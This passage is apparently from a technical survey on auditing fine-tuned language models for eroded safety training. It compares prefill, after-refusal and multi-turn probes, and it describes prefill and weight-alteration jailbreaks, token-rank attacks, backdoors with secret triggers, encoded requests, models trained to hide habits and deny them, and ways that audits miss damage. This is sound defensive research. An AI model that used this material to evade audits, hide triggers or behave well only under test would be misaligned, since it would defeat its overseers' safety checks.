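| Training data, questions and a benchmark the auditor can adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
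| The same, with a summary of all the training data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with the summary and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best set of tools detected nearly three times as much as the benchmark alone. But with only 100 harmless audits, that rate allows a single false alarm, and if the researchers had allowed none, the best set would have detected only 6.2%. The last two rows are also far apart at 1% but almost equal at 5%. A few extreme scores evidently have a large effect on the 1% column, so the 5% column is a better guide. At 5%, detection roughly doubles, from 29.4% to 60.1%.

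Most of the gain came from access to the training data, which let the auditor guess what the customer had taught the model and adapt the benchmark. The auditor asked the models only single-turn questions, and the researchers suggest adding prefill and multi-turn chat in the future. The results therefore support fitting a test to the training data but don't measure the value of any of the three probes.

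The auditor still often gave high scores to models with harmless fine-tuning, and some of those scores were justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted these high scores as false alarms because they wanted to catch malicious customers, but a tester looking for eroded safety training would count some of them as correct detections.

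Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be high if damaged models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models were adversarial, the best set of tools would flag five or six of them and about ten harmless ones. That might be acceptable if someone reviews the flagged models. An audit that used only the training data and questions cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured what prefilling added, but for a different task. They trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattery or a covert political loyalty, and to deny having them. An auditing agent tried to identify each habit, first through ordinary chat and then with one extra tool.

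| Agent's tools | Habits identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and simple sampling tools, including prefill | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and a set of varied prefills written by another model | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts of multi-turn tests | 30.9% |

The ability to prefill didn't help on its own, because the agents often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. Varied openings helped a lot. The transcripts made the results slightly worse, apparently because agents relied on them instead of exploring. A fixed battery avoids this problem because it runs every test regardless of the other results. The percentages can't be applied to eroded refusals, but they support the earlier conclusion that a prefill probe depends heavily on its openings.

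### When one probe is weak

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. One defence, SEAM, is meant to make such fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The researchers applied SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the model by using the same generic prefill for every request and, separately, by altering its weights directly to weaken its refusals. The table gives the harmful-response rates.

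| Request set | No attack | Fixed prefill | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 10% | 93% |

A battery with only the fixed prefill would have passed a model that did badly on the other test. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because each request got one prefill but 96 altered versions of the model, and any harmful answer counted. The rates were only 4% to 5% with a single altered version chosen at random, and 58%, 84% and 8% with one chosen in advance using other requests. A single prefill therefore did slightly better than a single altered model on HarmBench. With five altered versions chosen in advance, the HarmBench rate rose to 90%, so the weakness was real and easy for a persistent attacker to find.

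The prefill was also weak. Even without the SEAM defence, the model gave harmful answers to only 11% of HarmBench requests when the prefill was used. Bach and colleagues reported 90.1% for the same released model with longer prefills, although their test differed in other ways.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports very similar experiments and concludes that current defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment. The weight test can't show that alignment is shallow in the sense used here, because it doesn't measure where in an answer the safety training acts. It shows that someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with little effort. This matters to a company about to release a model openly, but much less to a customer who uses a hosted model through an API.

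### Reading the results together

The table below shows how to interpret combinations of results for a suspect model and its reference model. "Strong" and "weak" describe a result on its own, while "weaker" means that the suspect did worse than the reference by more than chance would explain. The first column covers only whether the answer opens with a refusal.

| Opening refusal | Prefill probe | After-refusal probe | Multi-turn probe | Likely condition |
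|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, unchanged | Strong, unchanged | Strong, unchanged | Strong, unchanged | No loss that the battery can detect |
| Strong, unchanged | Weak, unchanged | Strong, unchanged | Unchanged | Shallow from the start |
| Strong, unchanged | Weaker | Unchanged or weaker | Unchanged or weaker | Deep safety training, eroded at later positions |
| Weaker | Weak, unchanged | Strong, unchanged | Probably weaker | Shallow safety training, eroded at the opening |
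| Unchanged or slightly weaker | Weak, unchanged | Much weaker | Unknown | Refusing no longer leads to stopping |
| Much weaker | Weaker, or already weak | Much weaker | Probably weaker | Broad loss of safety training |
| Strong, unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weaker | A loss specific to conversations, or a change in the tester model |

Some rows have more support than others. Kazdan and colleagues found the patterns for an eroded opening, for refusing without stopping and for broad loss, but they ran no multi-turn probes. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma model on Alpaca, and its results fit the pattern for erosion at later positions, at least on the prefill probe. The multi-turn entries are mostly inferences, and the last row is a guess at what the loss it describes would look like. Testing models whose condition is already known would show whether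 these patterns hold.

A model with shallow safety training already does so badly on prefill tests that its score has little room to get worse, so an after-refusal probe is more likely to reveal new damage. If the judge reads whole answers, the first-turn refusal test also catches a model that refuses and then helps, and the after-refusal probe mainly helps locate the fault.

A model that passes every test may still have lost some of its safety training. Kaplan recommends reporting such a result as a limit on the size of the undetected change. For example, if the suspect model's harmful-response rate is 1 percentage point higher than the reference model's and the margin of error is 4 points, testers should report that a rise of up to 5 points is still possible, rather than that nothing changed.

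### Reasoning can hide the damage

Kaplan's results also show that all three probes could miss damage if the model reasons before answering. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on but was clearly damaged with it off. The table shows how far it had moved from the version trained only on correct advice. A judge scored its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 7, and another set of questions measured how often it declined to seek more power or resources than it needed.

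| Share of harmful training answers | Score on harmful requests, reasoning on | Score on harmful requests, reasoning off | Declines extra power, reasoning on | Declines extra power, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.00 | −1.43 | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −0.18 | −3.09 | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

Letting the model reason for 256 tokens hid about four fifths of the change in its answers about power at the 75% level. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training another chance to take effect. The experiment used one small reasoning model, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in larger ones.

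Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a test with reasoning on doesn't cover every way people will use the model. Some interfaces also allow prefilling only when reasoning is off. If the first-turn refusal test runs with reasoning on, a gap between its result and the prefilling result may come from the reasoning setting rather than the depth of the safety training. To compare the two, the tester also needs a first-turn result with reasoning off.

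### Training to the probe

Once developers know which probes a battery contains, they can train models to pass them. Recovery training does this to some extent, because its examples look just like a prefill probe. The model may learn to stop helping with harmful requests in general, or only in situations that resemble those examples.

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) argues that recovery training can leave a model's safety shallow in a way that an ordinary prefill probe misses. Suppose that after a harmful opening, a refusal token has a probability of 95% and the most likely harmful token ranks second, with 2%. The model will nearly always refuse and pass the probe, but an attacker who controls how the software picks tokens can skip the refusals and choose lower-ranked harmful continuations. The paper reports that this attack works on models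 trained to recover. It proposes training that limits the model's attention to the harmful opening, and reports up to a 4.7-fold improvement in a standard harmfulness score under the attack.

This weakness mainly concerns open-weight models, since users of a hosted model rarely have that much control over token selection. A tester with the weights can check for it by recording both whether the model refuses and where harmful continuations rank. If the model refuses more often after recovery training but harmful tokens still rank near the top, the improvement is less secure than the depth curve suggests.

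In AuditBench, which covers a different setting, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models against prompts and prefills that had produced confessions of hidden habits. The training also made confessions less frequent with new prompts and prefills, so a tester can't assume that new questions will get around it. In the hardest group of models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

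New openings are still better than old ones, so a tester should keep some requests and openings private and include styles and lengths that the developer's recovery examples didn't cover. An attack that supplies no opening is a further check, as it was for Qi, Panda and colleagues' recovery-trained model.

A model may also pass because it recognises the test. When Wang and colleagues inserted earlier assistant messages describing serious misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that it hadn't written them. They had no examples of comparable misconduct by the model itself, so they couldn't tell how often it would deny writing its own messages. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones revealed no less damage than the others. This suggests that recognising a test doesn't hide accidental erosion, though a model could still deliberately behave well when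 it suspects one.

### Hidden triggers and encoded requests

Suppose someone trains the bookshop assistant to name the culprit only if the customer's message contains a secret word. A tester who doesn't know the word can prefill the answer, supply a refusal or talk for ten turns, and each time the assistant may behave exactly as it did before that training.

The three probes change the text around a harmful request, but they can't reveal behavior that depends on a hidden trigger unless the trigger is in the conversation. If x is the request and t the trigger, the training has changed P(answer | x, t) but may have left P(answer | x) almost the same, so changing the depth or number of turns doesn't help without t. Guessing t is impractical, because even a trigger of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values.

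The probes also miss encoded requests, for a similar reason. The customer teaches the model to read and answer in a secret code, but the model still refuses the same requests in plain language. All the standard requests and openings are in plain language, so the probes never trigger the new behaviour. Even if an encoded answer appeared, an ordinary judge would probably classify it as gibberish.

A probe could still catch such a model indirectly if the training had also weakened its ordinary refusals. An attacker can make this less likely by including refusals of harmful requests that lack the trigger in the training data, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues did when they trained a model to respond to a secret trigger phrase.

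The best remedy is access to the training data. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, some auditors worked out the trigger or the code from the examples, used it in their own requests and got harmful answers. With all the tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, auditors caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The hardest attack to catch was training a model on number sequences written by another, misaligned model, because nothing in the data looked harmful. When harmful examples made up only 1% of the data, a summary of the whole set helped, since an auditor who reads a few examples at random will probably miss them.

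A tester without the data might get the model to reveal its own trigger. One of the hidden habits Sheshadri and colleagues studied was giving only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. Agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered it. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work there, and agents identified the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. But a trigger that is a meaningless string of letters may not appear as readily as an employer, which users naturally mention in conversation.

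### Choosing probes with limited access and budget

The number of tokens a model writes roughly measures how much compute each test needs. With 330 requests and 500-token replies, a first-turn refusal test takes 165,000 tokens. A prefill probe at one depth, with 200-token continuations, takes 66,000. Ten-turn conversations take 1.65 million, and the control in separate conversations takes another 1.65 million.

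- With chat access only, judge the whole of every first-turn answer, including anything after a refusal. This costs almost nothing extra. Then spend what is left on a multi-turn probe, with fewer requests if necessary, and run its control in separate conversations.
- If the interface accepts prefills, add one prefill depth at which the reference model fails about half the time. This is usually the cheapest way to look for erosion beyond the opening. If the reference model fails even with short openings, use a supplied refusal instead.
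- With the weights, also record the probability of refusing and the rank of harmful continuations. Before an open release, include a test that alters the weights, because attackers will be able to do the same.
- A company that sells fine-tuning should examine the training data first and build some of its tests from what it finds. No standard probe can replace this.
- For a reasoning model, run the tests with reasoning on and off. If the budget doesn't allow both, use the setting that customers will use for a release decision, and switch reasoning off when looking for damage from fine-tuning.
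- With a very small budget, put enough requests into one well-chosen probe. Four probes with 35 requests each would miss most moderate losses and raise more false alarms.
- To check many models, screen them with a cheap test and retest only those it flags, using new requests. If each stage wrongly flags 10% of intact models by chance, the two together flag about 1%. If each catches 90% of damaged ones, the two together catch 81%. The stages need different judges too, because a judge that misreads a model's style will probably make the same mistake twice.
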